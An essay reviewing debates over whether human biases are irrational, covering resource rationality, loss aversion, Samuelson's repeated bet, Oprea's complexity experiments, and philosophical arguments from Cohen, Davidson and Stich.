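This person's estimate of the danger is biased. The method samples extreme outcomes too often and then gives them less weight to compensate, but this correction is incomplete when there are only a few samples. After one sample, the estimated loss is a billion, six times the true expected loss. Lieder and colleagues justify the method as a trade of bias for variance, which is only approximately right for small samples. In this example, the average squared error after one sample is five times larger than with ordinary sampling (25/36 against 5/36, in units of a billion squared). The method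 is better because it leads to a better choice. Someone who drew one ordinary sample would agree to play five times out of six. Lieder and colleagues accept that the method sacrifices accurate beliefs for good decisions.

If people sample this way, they should overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that the more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). Estimates were about 160 times too high for murder and about 4% too low for headaches. Murder is also far rarer than headaches, so the general tendency to overestimate rare events could explain part of this pattern. An earlier experiment by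 Christopher Madan and colleagues avoids this problem. Participants repeatedly chose a gamble that produced an extreme and a moderate result equally often. Most thought of the extreme result first, and when it was a loss, they also judged it more frequent.

### Costs chosen to fit the behaviour

Critics object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable assumptions about effort and harm. For example, the researcher could explain why someone checks the front door only once before bed by assuming that checking is tiresome, and explain ten checks by assuming that checking takes little effort or that a burglary would be especially bad. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ma and Woodford pointed out that researchers had no principled way to decide which mental limits to assume, and that their assumptions differed widely.

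The 2018 work is open to this objection. Lieder and colleagues fitted a version of their model that learns from experience to three data sets. They estimated that people imagined one outcome before choosing in one data set, two in another and nine in the third, and that the share of choices made at random ranged from none to 64%. Participants may have tried harder in some experiments than in others, but the researchers inferred these numbers from the participants' choices and did not measure them separately.

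The model cannot fit every result, however. With settings taken from other data, a version for gambles with stated odds could not reproduce the circular preferences people showed in one experiment. After Lieder and colleagues fitted the learning version to one set of gambles, it correctly predicted which option people generally preferred in 90% of 60 new ones. But a rival model based on memories of past choices was significantly better at predicting exactly how often people chose each option. Predictive success also does not show that people are using their mental resources well, since a model can accurately describe a wasteful habit. Lieder and colleagues concede that, without independent measurements of those resources, they can conclude only that these biases *could* be resource-rational.

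Lieder and Griffiths reply to the general objection that researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. They present resource rationality mainly as a way of finding hypotheses about how the mind works, and agree that its successes cannot prove that people are rational. They also admit that researchers might publish only the analyses that work, though they have seen no sign of this.

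Matteo Colombo, a philosopher at Tilburg University, raised the further difficulty that if people may also use rough heuristics to choose between heuristics, they will often miss the best one. The theory does not specify how far they can fall short before they count as irrational. Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers should always state the goals, mental limits and environment they are judging someone against. This is fair, but it applies equally to researchers who call a bias rational.

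### When a good heuristic fails

Even a well-chosen heuristic can fail when the environment changes. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated the frequency of a cause of death more when it typically attracted more media coverage. If people draw their examples from the news, editors have already selected the extreme events, and favouring extreme memories exaggerates them further.

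Suppose a trip has a benefit of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a value of −100,000. The trip's expected value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it is worth taking. Someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to probability times size will think of the disaster first about 9% of the time. If news reports make such disasters 100 times as common in this person's memory as in reality, that rises to 91%. Thinking for longer will not help, because the method corrects for the size of outcomes but not for how often the news reports them. The estimate will settle at 1 − 10 = −9, so the person will stay at home.

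Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may suit the environments people evolved in better than modern ones. This may explain why a bias exists, but it does not make the resulting choice a good one today. A traveller who can easily look up the accident rate has a better method than relying on memory. The explanation also gives researchers another assumption to adjust, since they know much less about ancestral environments than about present ones.

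A heuristic can also fail in particular cases while working well on average. Davis and Marcus, two critics of the theory, argued that if bounded rationality means anything, people must balance effort against decision quality optimally, and that they plainly do not. Lieder and Griffiths replied that finding the perfect balance every time would take too much thought. A sensible method of controlling effort has to do well on average across the situations a person will meet, and it will sometimes lead to too little thought and sometimes too much.

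This is a good defence of the theory, but a poor excuse for using a heuristic where it obviously fails. Suppose that taking the first acceptable product costs a shopper $1 on average, while comparing all the products would take time worth $5. The shortcut is sensible for groceries. If the same shopper takes the first acceptable mortgage and pays thousands of dollars too much, the shortcut's good record with groceries does not justify her choice. The effort of deciding when to think harder is no excuse either, because she can easily tell a mortgage from groceries. Lieder and Griffiths accept this principle, and call a simple heuristic "resource-irrational" when accuracy matters enough and careful thought would do sufficiently better.

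Choices between laboratory gambles with stated odds and prizes are harder to defend. Participants could multiply and add instead of imagining outcomes, and Lieder and colleagues concede that not doing so appears suboptimal. In people's defence, they say that such gambles are very rare outside the laboratory, usually involve small or hypothetical sums, and require arithmetic that many people find slow and difficult. They think people should calculate when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort.

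### Tests of resource rationality

Researchers can test resource rationality more strictly by controlling what people gain and lose by taking longer to decide. In one common task, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they earn points for correct answers. They can take as long as they like over each answer, but a slow answer leaves less time for others. In 2006 Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence people should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this. Resource rationality therefore failed to describe behaviour in this task, and the finding also contradicts the common view that people decide too quickly. A defender of the theory could suggest that participants dislike being wrong regardless of the points, but that would need separate evidence.

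Changing the difficulty of a task can help to show whether people make errors because their method is faulty or because their mental resources are limited. Children under about eight to twelve often combine different sources of information poorly. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bejjanki and Aslin describe an experiment with a simpler task, in which six- and seven-year-olds were as good as adults at combining what they had learned with what they saw. The children apparently had a sound method but lacked the mental resources to use it on harder problems.

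In three experiments reported in *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) made mental shortcuts progressively less effective. Models with simple representations fitted participants' behaviour best when the shortcuts worked, and models with complex representations fitted best when they did not. Participants in the easier tasks therefore probably made errors because a shortcut was good enough, and not because they were incapable of anything better. Critics had taken persistent errors in perceptual tasks as evidence that the mind can represent what it sees only in a simple form. The result supports resource rationality, but it would also fit the looser idea that people try harder when an easy method stops working. To show that people strike the best balance between effort and accuracy, researchers would also need to measure how burdensome the extra effort is.

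## What a choice can and cannot reveal about a person's goals

Whether a decision was a mistake also depends on what the person was trying to achieve. Suppose a woman turns down an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000, although the bet is worth $500 on average. She may need the money for rent, suspect a trick, hate losing, or have thought no further than the possible loss. A choice depends on a person's goals, beliefs, circumstances and reasoning, so someone who observes only the choice cannot tell which of these explains it, a difficulty economists call an identification problem.

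Now suppose that the same woman agrees to play the bet 100 times and settle up at the end. She can expect to win $50,000 on average, and she will lose money overall only if she wins 33 bets or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Her second choice rules out some explanations of the first, but not all:

| Why she might refuse one bet | Would she accept 100? | Is refusing one bet a mistake? |
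|---|---|---|
| She thinks the coin is rigged against her | No | Only if she has no grounds for thinking so |
| If she lost, she could not pay the rent | Probably, since an overall loss is so unlikely | No |
| Losing $1,000 would hurt more than winning $2,000 would please her | Probably, for the same reason | Not if she is right about her feelings |
| She saw the possible loss and stopped thinking | Perhaps, if the larger offer makes her consider the odds | Probably |

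The last three explanations all fit both choices, and they disagree about whether she made a mistake.

### Why more observations do not settle the matter

More observations of the woman's choices would eliminate more explanations, but never enough to leave just one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They split the person into a goal, R, and a "planner", p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. If π is the person's complete behaviour, an explanation fits whenever

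p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that goal, because a planner could ignore its goal and always produce that behaviour.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

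- The woman has no goals and just behaves as she does.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing what she does, and she gets it wrong every time.

An absurd explanation of a person's choices needs little more than a list of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it will behave the same way as someone who wants to lose money and is correspondingly bad at losing it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

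Nobody seriously believes the absurd explanations. People often attribute goals and errors to each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. We can sensibly assume that the woman would rather have money than lose it, but her behaviour alone cannot prove it. Asking her would help only if the researcher also assumed that she is honest and knows her own mind. An economist who treats every choice as showing what a person prefers makes a similar assumption, as does a psychologist who treats every departure from expected utility as an error. Both need to defend their assumptions with something other than the choices they are interpreting.

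### One bet or a hundred

Paul Samuelson's 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty* describes how he offered lunch colleagues a bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to play 100 times. Samuelson argued that if a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, he cannot accept the series and still be maximising expected utility.

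His proof works backwards from the last bet. The colleague would turn down that bet however much he had already won or lost, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The condition about wealth is demanding, because a series of 100 bets that each win $2,000 or lose $1,000 could leave a player anywhere from $100,000 poorer to $200,000 richer. Someone who refuses one bet today but would take it with another $50,000 in the bank may not be inconsistent. Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that a long series can be acceptable in such a case.

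In a 2000 paper, Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximises expected utility of wealth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. This makes it hard to believe that anyone who maximises expected utility of wealth would turn down the first bet at every level of wealth.

His reasoning also applies to the $2,000 bet. If the woman refuses it, the next $2,000 must be worth no more to her than the last $1,000 she already has. Suppose that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. A dollar at the top of this $3,000 range is then worth at most half as much as a dollar at the bottom. If she refuses at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must at least halve with every $3,000 she gains. Counting a dollar at her present wealth as 1, the most that any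 prize could be worth is

3,000 + 1,500 + 750 + … = 6,000

A loss of $4,500 would cost her at least

3,000 × 1 + 1,500 × 2 = 6,000

She would therefore turn down an even chance of losing $4,500 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so the falling value of extra money poorly explains a habit of refusing bets like the first one.

The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 against judging a single event by its long-run average, as Wedell and Bockenholt (1990) describe in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*. A bet that either wins $2,000 or loses $1,000 can average a gain of $500 over many plays, but someone who plays once never receives that amount. Lopes simulated 100 businesses that each charged $100 for a bet with an infinite average payout. After a million sales each, 90 were still in profit, although all would go bankrupt in the very long run.

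Lopes and others also proposed that people choose with an aspiration level in mind, such as ending up no worse off than they started. A single bet misses that target half the time, but a series of a hundred almost never does, so a person with this goal would refuse the single bet and accept the series.

Samuelson had already considered a similar rule, under which a person takes whichever option will more probably leave her better off. It would have her accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead her in circles:

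- Option X: a 51% chance of winning $10 and a 49% chance of losing $1,000
- Option Y: nothing
- Option Z: a 51% chance of losing $10 and a 49% chance of winning $1,000

The rule favours X over Y and Y over Z. But it also favours Z over X, since Z turns out better unless X wins $10 and Z loses $10, which happens only 26% of the time.

A fixed aspiration level does not produce circular preferences, because it gives each option a single score, the probability of reaching the target. Samuelson's proof does not apply to it either, because if the woman is $50,000 ahead with one bet left, she cannot miss her target and has no reason to refuse the bet. But if reaching the target were her only goal, she would refuse an even chance of losing $1 or winning $1 million. Wedell and Bockenholt therefore describe a version in which people first discard options that are too likely to fall short, then choose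 among the rest by another standard, such as the average payout.

Their own experiment suggests that people think differently about repeated bets than about single ones. People often choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $100, yet ask a higher price for the second when selling it. Excluding ties, 55 students contradicted themselves this way in 52% of comparisons when they imagined playing the bets once, and in 29% when they imagined playing them ten times.

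Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983), in *Risk*, replied to Lopes with a different explanation. They suggested that moving the reference point in prospect theory can reverse people's preferences. For example, suppose the woman counts each dollar lost as 2.5 dollars gained. One bet is then worth

½ × 2,000 − ½ × 2.5 × 1,000 = −250

so she refuses. If she adds up all 100 bets before comparing the total with her starting wealth, losses are so rare that the extra weight on them takes only about $2 off the average of $50,000, and she accepts. But if she moved her reference point after every bet, each new one would look as bad as the first, and Samuelson's argument would apply.

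One set of values can therefore explain both choices, but that does not make both wise. Similar opportunities come up repeatedly, and someone who refuses 100 of them one at a time forgoes $50,000 on average. Samuelson thought the error was accepting the series, but Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, notes that some behavioural researchers think it is a mistake to refuse a single bet. In experiments described in *Risk Aversion or Myopia*, many people who had declined a series of bets accepted it once they saw the probabilities of the possible totals. They had probably declined because they misjudged the odds, not because they had an unusual goal.

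### Is loss aversion real, and is it an error?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A meta-analysis by Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average weight of 1.955, meaning that losing a dollar counts about as much as gaining two. A person with exactly this weight would accept the $2,000 bet, but it would be worth only $22.50 to her.

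David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not generally have more impact than gains. In their view, much of the evidence for loss aversion can equally reflect a preference for leaving things as they are. The woman who refuses the bet avoids a possible loss, but she also does nothing, so her refusal does not show whether she wanted to avoid the loss or to leave things as they were. Averaging more studies cannot solve this problem if they all offer the same kind of choice.

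A large replication provides only indirect evidence of how people weigh losses against gains. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reported that the original results held up in the first direct replication of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article presenting prospect theory, but most problems in that article involved only gains or only losses. Together with the meta-analysis, the replication makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour. Gal and Rucker's question about its cause remains reasonable, though, and researchers could investigate it by making the bet go ahead unless people opt out.

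Loss aversion need not be an error, even when it is well established. If losing $1,000 would distress the woman more than winning $2,000 would please her, she has a good reason to refuse the bet. She would be mistaken if she overestimated how bad she would feel, but we cannot tell from her refusal whether she did.

The estimated weight also explains less than it seems to. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, see prospect theory as the latest stage of a "repair program". When people's choices did not fit the average payout, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. When choices did not fit expected utility either, later researchers adjusted the probabilities and added a separate weight for losses. Berg and Gigerenzer call a similar practice in fairness research close to circular, because researchers infer from people's generosity that they care about others, then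 cite that concern to explain the generosity. Loss aversion has the same problem if a researcher infers the weight from a refusal and then uses it to explain that refusal. A weight estimated from some choices becomes informative when it correctly predicts others.

### The same pattern without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these choices have much to do with risk. He asked participants to value sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes that each contained $25 and 10 empty ones. In the risky version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which he called a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes for certain, which was $22.50 in this example. Participants chose between the boxes and each payment on a list of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed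 how much they valued the boxes.

In the risky version, the 184 people in the main experiment behaved much as prospect theory predicts. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong with the mirrors, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. A mirror of the woman's bet would have 50 boxes containing $2,000 and 50 containing a loss of $1,000, and would pay $500 for certain. Turning it down could not reflect a dislike of losing, yet many participants turned down smaller offers of this kind.

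People who showed the pattern strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make when an option is hard to value. If he is right, "loss aversion" is the wrong name for much of this behaviour, but the behaviour may still be a mistake. It clearly is one in the case of the mirrors, since participants gave up money and got nothing in return. He allows, however, that a shortcut could be worth the effort it saves, which is the idea behind resource rationality.

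A dislike of complicated options could explain only some of the participants' valuations. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) treats this dislike as a preference by subtracting a penalty for complexity from expected utility. Such a penalty could explain why people undervalued a mirror worth $22.50, but not why they overvalued an equally complicated one worth $2.50.

Oprea's critics think his participants were confused. In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) point out that 75% of them gave at least one wrong answer to questions about how the payments worked. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above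 a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

As in the studies of confidence, random errors near the end of a scale are mostly in one direction. On a scale from $0 to $25, careless answers will usually be too high for an option worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50, which resembles the pattern.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that their errors fell sharply as the software corrected them. Even among participants who made no errors, the *mean* valuation of the mirrors still differed from the correct value in the usual direction, and the correlation between the two versions remained. Both sides' figures can be right, because at least half of the careful participants could have valued a mirror correctly while a minority made large errors in one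 direction. Carelessness would also produce such one-sided errors on such a scale.

In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that people may answer almost at random, but says this is one of the shortcuts he meant to measure. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people also answer this way in simpler experiments, and later evidence suggests they do so much less. For *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and checked whether participants understood what each option would pay. In the simplest risky choices, participants took the safe option 74% of the time, whereas someone who cared only about the average payout would have taken it half the time. Among participants who were not confused, this caution persisted in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones. Difficulty may explain some of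 the caution, but most of it seems to depend on real risk.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objects to Oprea's conclusion, not his data. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the choices prospect theory describes were rational, and they based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which involves no risk. Finding the same pattern in riskless tasks therefore supports their theory. The disagreement is partly about words, because Oprea uses "preference" only for what is good for a person, while most economists use it for whatever people choose. Oprea says he too regards prospect theory as a description of behaviour and objects only to reading it as a description of people's tastes.

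### Goals that could excuse anything

It is easier to show that people misunderstood an option than to show that they wanted the wrong thing. Bernheim and colleagues use the example of sugary drinks. Researchers might find that buyers do not know the health risks or overlook them. But if someone knows and considers all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact can prove her wrong.

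Researchers can also be wrong about a person's goal. In *We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (Works in Progress, 2022), Collins imagines someone who buys a fancy car and saves too little for retirement. A researcher who assumes that the buyer wants a comfortable old age will see an error. But if the buyer wants to show potential partners or business associates that he is rich, the expense is useful because someone without money could not afford it. Teaching him about pensions would not address that goal, and Collins suggests that he may need a different way to signal his wealth.

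Someone defending a choice as rational can always invent a goal that it serves. They can say that a man who buys an expensive car wants to look rich, or that he wants to look sensible if he buys a cheap one. Collins sees the same problem with biases. A researcher can blame loss aversion, overconfidence or impatience for almost any decision about a pension, and "if you can explain everything, you explain nothing". Economists' formal models of what people want have a similar weakness. Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review of 50 years of research that found these models fit past choices well but had little or no power to predict new ones.

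A proposed goal is more credible when it predicts something besides the choice it was meant to excuse. If the man buys the car to impress people, he should spend more on things others can see than on things they can't, and lose interest in an expensive model that looks like a cheap one. Even if he does both, he may be making a mistake. The people he hopes to impress may not care about cars, or a cheaper purchase might have impressed them just as much.

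## Whether to presume a choice rational until shown otherwise

When several explanations fit a choice, researchers have to decide which to try first. The presumption of rationality is the working rule that a choice counts as reasonable until specific evidence shows otherwise. For example, if a man buys an expensive car while saving little for retirement, an economist who follows this rule will look for a sensible reason before calling the purchase a mistake.

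People who defend human reasoning often run three claims together:

- No experiment could show that people are irrational.
- Researchers should treat a choice as reasonable until they have evidence against it.
- Most human thought and choice is in fact reasonable.

The presumption that a choice is rational is a rule about where researchers should start. It assumes that experiments can show irrationality, since otherwise there would be no point in waiting for evidence. It does not depend on whether most choices are in fact reasonable, just as courts would still presume defendants innocent if they learned that most were guilty.

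### Cohen and the source of the rules

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the best-known case for the claim about experiments in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), where he argued that psychologists had misread their own results. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 29 commentaries, including replies from Kahneman and Tversky.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out Cohen's argument and then attacks it. It has four steps:

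1. The evidence for any rule of good reasoning is people's intuitions about whether particular inferences are sound.
2. A philosopher who wants to know how people *should* reason looks for the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason looks for the simplest principles that fit the same intuitions.
4. Both therefore arrive at the same principles, so the underlying ability cannot be faulty.

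Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, which is what she says. A tired speaker can produce an ungrammatical sentence without having forgotten the grammar, and Cohen thought errors of reasoning were like this.

Cohen's argument therefore defends people's ability to reason, but not their choices. Borg (2022), in *In Defence of Individual Rationality*, describes a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Cohen could call this a slip by someone who can reason perfectly well, but a shopkeeper who priced the ball at 10 cents for this reason would still have made a mistake.

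Stich objected that Cohen assumed everyone shares one reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and only evidence can show whether people differ as much in how they reason. If they do, Cohen has to say whose intuitions set the standard. Letting each person's intuitions decide would make any stupid inference correct for someone who finds it natural. Letting the majority decide would also make it correct to ignore regression toward the mean when making predictions, because most people do.

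Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett proposed that people should look instead to the principles that experts accept after reflection. Most people defer to statisticians about regression to the mean once they hear of it. But experts can be wrong. Miller and Sanjurjo, for example, proved that the benchmark used by researchers on the hot hand was false. A benchmark therefore needs a good argument even when experts accept it.

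Cohen could reply that a proof also rests on intuition, because a reader has to find each step convincing. That is true, but people can use their intuitions about simple steps to correct their intuition about the whole problem. Someone who first says the ball costs 10 cents will withdraw that answer when she adds 10 cents to $1.10 and gets $1.20. An experiment can therefore show that people have reasoned badly by standards they accept.

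### The principle of charity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion by asking how anyone could interpret a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that an interpreter cannot tell what the stranger's words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together. If he keeps making the same sound when a rabbit appears, the interpreter can then guess that the sound means "rabbit" and test the guess on other sentences.

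The principle applies to familiar people as well. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig gives the example of a woman who believes there is a gun in a desk drawer. We would not say she believed this unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that the desk is bigger than the drawer. We can recognize a person's belief as irrational only if they also hold many sensible ones.

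This supports the claim that people are mostly reasonable if we count all their everyday beliefs, such as those about desks and drawers, but it is little help in judging a disputed choice. A person who got one decision in twenty wrong would still be easy to interpret, and we could not use the principle of charity to identify the wrong decision. Davidson treated the general assumption as indispensable but thought an interpreter could be wrong about any particular belief. Ludwig likewise allows that experiments could show that most people fall short of *some* standard of rationality, which is all a researcher needs to call one choice a mistake.

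Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, went further and held that when we describe people as having beliefs, we treat them as fully rational, so we cannot coherently describe someone as having irrational beliefs. If he is right, nobody can reason irrationally, because reasoning requires beliefs and anyone who reasoned irrationally would have none.

Stich's counterexample is an experiment by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Participants saw four cards, each with one half covered, and a rule: if a card has a circle on its left half, it also has one on its right half. They had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to tell whether the rule was true of the cards. The only cards that could break it were the one showing a circle on the left and the one showing no circle on the right. Only five of 128 university students chose correctly. Many chose the card with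 a circle on the left, either alone or with the card showing a circle on the right.

The experimenters then sometimes uncovered the card that students had wrongly ignored, which had a circle on its left half. Many students agreed that this card made the rule false, but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. The students understood the rule but held two conflicting beliefs, and it is coherent to describe them this way. Stich suggests that we need only assume people are similar to us to describe them as having beliefs, and we can easily imagine making this error ourselves.

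Charity can still help researchers decide what to investigate first. Ludwig points out that "if" often suggests more than it literally means. For example, a card cheat who says that a card is an ace if it has a certain mark also implies that every ace has the mark. Participants who read the rule this way would have a reason to choose the card with a circle on the right. On that reading, however, any of the four cards could break the rule, so those who chose two would still be wrong. Ludwig adds that inattention may explain the rest, which would mean that they made a mistake.

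When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 participants chose correctly. People can evidently handle the logic in a familiar setting, which supports Cohen's view of their competence. But the students who saw the circles still got the answer wrong.

### Evolution, learning and local knowledge

Dennett also argued that natural selection favours ways of reasoning that usually produce true beliefs. Stich answered with an experiment by John Garcia, who gave rats food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided the flavour, and later work found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The food had not caused the illness, and Stich suspects that it rarely does in the wild either. Yet a rat that avoids ten harmless foods may outlive one that eats a single poisonous food.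 Evolution can therefore favour a rule that is usually wrong, just as a good doctor, to avoid missing a cancer, calls back many healthy women after a mammogram.

A defender of rationality can accept this and say that the rat's rule is a good one. Stich also describes a species of toad that is harder to defend. The toad learns in one trial to avoid a nasty kind of millipede, but it keeps swallowing small metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Its way of choosing food suits the place where it evolved but fails badly in the laboratory.

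What is good for an animal's genes may also be bad for the animal. Suppose a light flashes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, at random, and a person wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing left wins 70% of the time. Both rats and people tend instead to divide their guesses in the same proportions as the flashes, which wins only

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time. Gigerenzer has shown that this habit could survive under natural selection, but the person in the experiment still takes home less money.

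Learning is a better reason for the presumption, because people can correct habits that lead to bad results. Someone who buys coffee every week soon finds out whether she likes a new brand, but a person who chooses a pension at 30 may not discover a mistake until 65. The presumption should therefore be stronger for choices that people repeat often and whose results they see quickly.

People also tend to know more about their own circumstances than researchers do. A man who takes a lower-paid job knows things about his commute, his health and his present boss that an economist can't see in a table of salaries. An essay on the economics website Econlib argues that researchers can easily make people look irrational by tightly constraining their choices. Outside a laboratory, people can ask questions, wait, compare or try again. Borg similarly notes that people often give more logical answers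 when experiments resemble everyday decisions, though she adds that many of the best-known findings replicate.

But local knowledge does not make every choice rational. In Oprea's experiment with boxes of money, the researcher gave participants all the facts that determined their payment, so a participant who turned down $22.50 for a smaller amount had no private information that would make the smaller amount worth more.

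The Econlib essay also asks why researchers who find so many biases in other people trust themselves to write rationally about those biases. But people who are prone to a mistake can still discover it if they have enough time, work the problem out on paper and have colleagues who check their work.

### Rationality as the predictable part of behaviour

Economists have a more practical reason to start by assuming that people are rational. In *Beyond Rationality?*, David Friedman repeats an argument from his textbook that rational behaviour is the consistent, and therefore predictable, part of what people do. An economist who assumes that shoppers want to save money can predict that they will buy less coffee when the price rises. To predict the exceptions, she would need a theory of which mistakes shoppers make, and Friedman knew of no satisfactory one when he wrote the textbook.

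Friedman now thinks Kahneman may have provided it. Economists had long wondered why the same people buy both insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which add to it. Kahneman's answer is that people sort chances roughly into impossible, possible and certain, and care most about changes from one category to another. Insurance makes the loss of a house impossible, and a ticket makes a fortune possible. But Friedman also offers a rational explanation, that people buy tickets for a few days of pleasant daydreams.

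Friedman makes a similar point about effort. Suppose one of two cars is worth $150 more to a buyer, and finding out which would cost her $100. Choosing at random costs her only $75 on average, so she is right not to investigate, although she will pick the worse car half the time. He accepts that economists could keep adding such costs and pleasures to their models indefinitely, and that "a sufficiently elaborate model can fit anything and predict nothing". He would keep an addition only if it helps predict something new.

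His argument is a good reason to assume rationality when forecasting a market, but a weak reason to think that any particular customer chose well. If half the customers overrate a coffee and half underrate it, the forecast of total sales may be accurate even though every customer is mistaken. Errors in the same direction are also predictable. An economist who assumed that wording makes no difference would have failed to predict the framing effect in the disease problem.

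### How much a flagged error proves

How far researchers should presume in people's favour depends on two things: how common errors are, and how well a test separates errors from reasonable behaviour. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose that researchers study 1,000 behaviours, 300 of which are errors. Their test flags 90% of the errors, but it also flags 40% of the reasonable behaviours, perhaps because some of its questions are ambiguous. It therefore flags 270 errors and 280 reasonable behaviours, and the chance that a flagged behaviour is an error is

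270 / (270 + 280) = 49%

A flag from this test is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose the researchers improve the test so that it flags only 5% of the reasonable behaviours, or 35 of them. The chance becomes

270 / (270 + 35) = 89%

The same calculation works for people who start with different views of human nature:

| Share of behaviours that are errors | Chance of error after a flag from the poor test | Chance of error after a flag from the improved test |
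|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 49% | 89% |
| 60% | 77% | 96% |

An optimist and a pessimist about human rationality can see the poor test flag the same behaviour, reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. If the improved test flags it, both should think the behaviour is probably an error. A researcher can therefore make progress by improving the test, even without settling how rational people are in general.

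Nobody knows the real percentages, and they must vary with how researchers pick the behaviours. Kahneman and Tversky designed problems on which the intuitive answer is wrong, so errors should be much more common in their experiments than in daily life. The bat-and-ball puzzle belongs near the bottom of the table, and a stranger's choice of job probably nearer the top.

False flags can also come from effects that do not exist. Friedman recalls that Kahneman told readers they had no choice but to accept the main findings on priming, the idea that subtle cues change how people behave. Most of the striking results later failed to replicate, and in 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had been too confident. A researcher who tests 20 independent versions of a false hypothesis, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. If she reports only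 that result, readers may debate whether the behavior is irrational before anyone has confirmed that it occurs.

### Do abler reasoners give the standard answer?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked to differences between participants for evidence about disputed benchmarks. They called the view that gaps between behaviour and benchmark never show real irrationality "Panglossian", after Voltaire's optimist. A Panglossian can attribute a gap to a passing lapse, limited mental capacity, a wrong benchmark or a misunderstood question. "Meliorists" think that people often reason badly and could learn to do better.

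Random lapses were the easiest of these to test. If every error came from momentary distraction, someone who failed one task would be no more likely to fail another. Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on different reasoning tasks, though Hitchcock (2000), in *Review of Stanovich, Who Is Rational?*, notes that one pair of tasks was an exception. Stanovich and West concluded that random lapses cannot explain all the mistakes.

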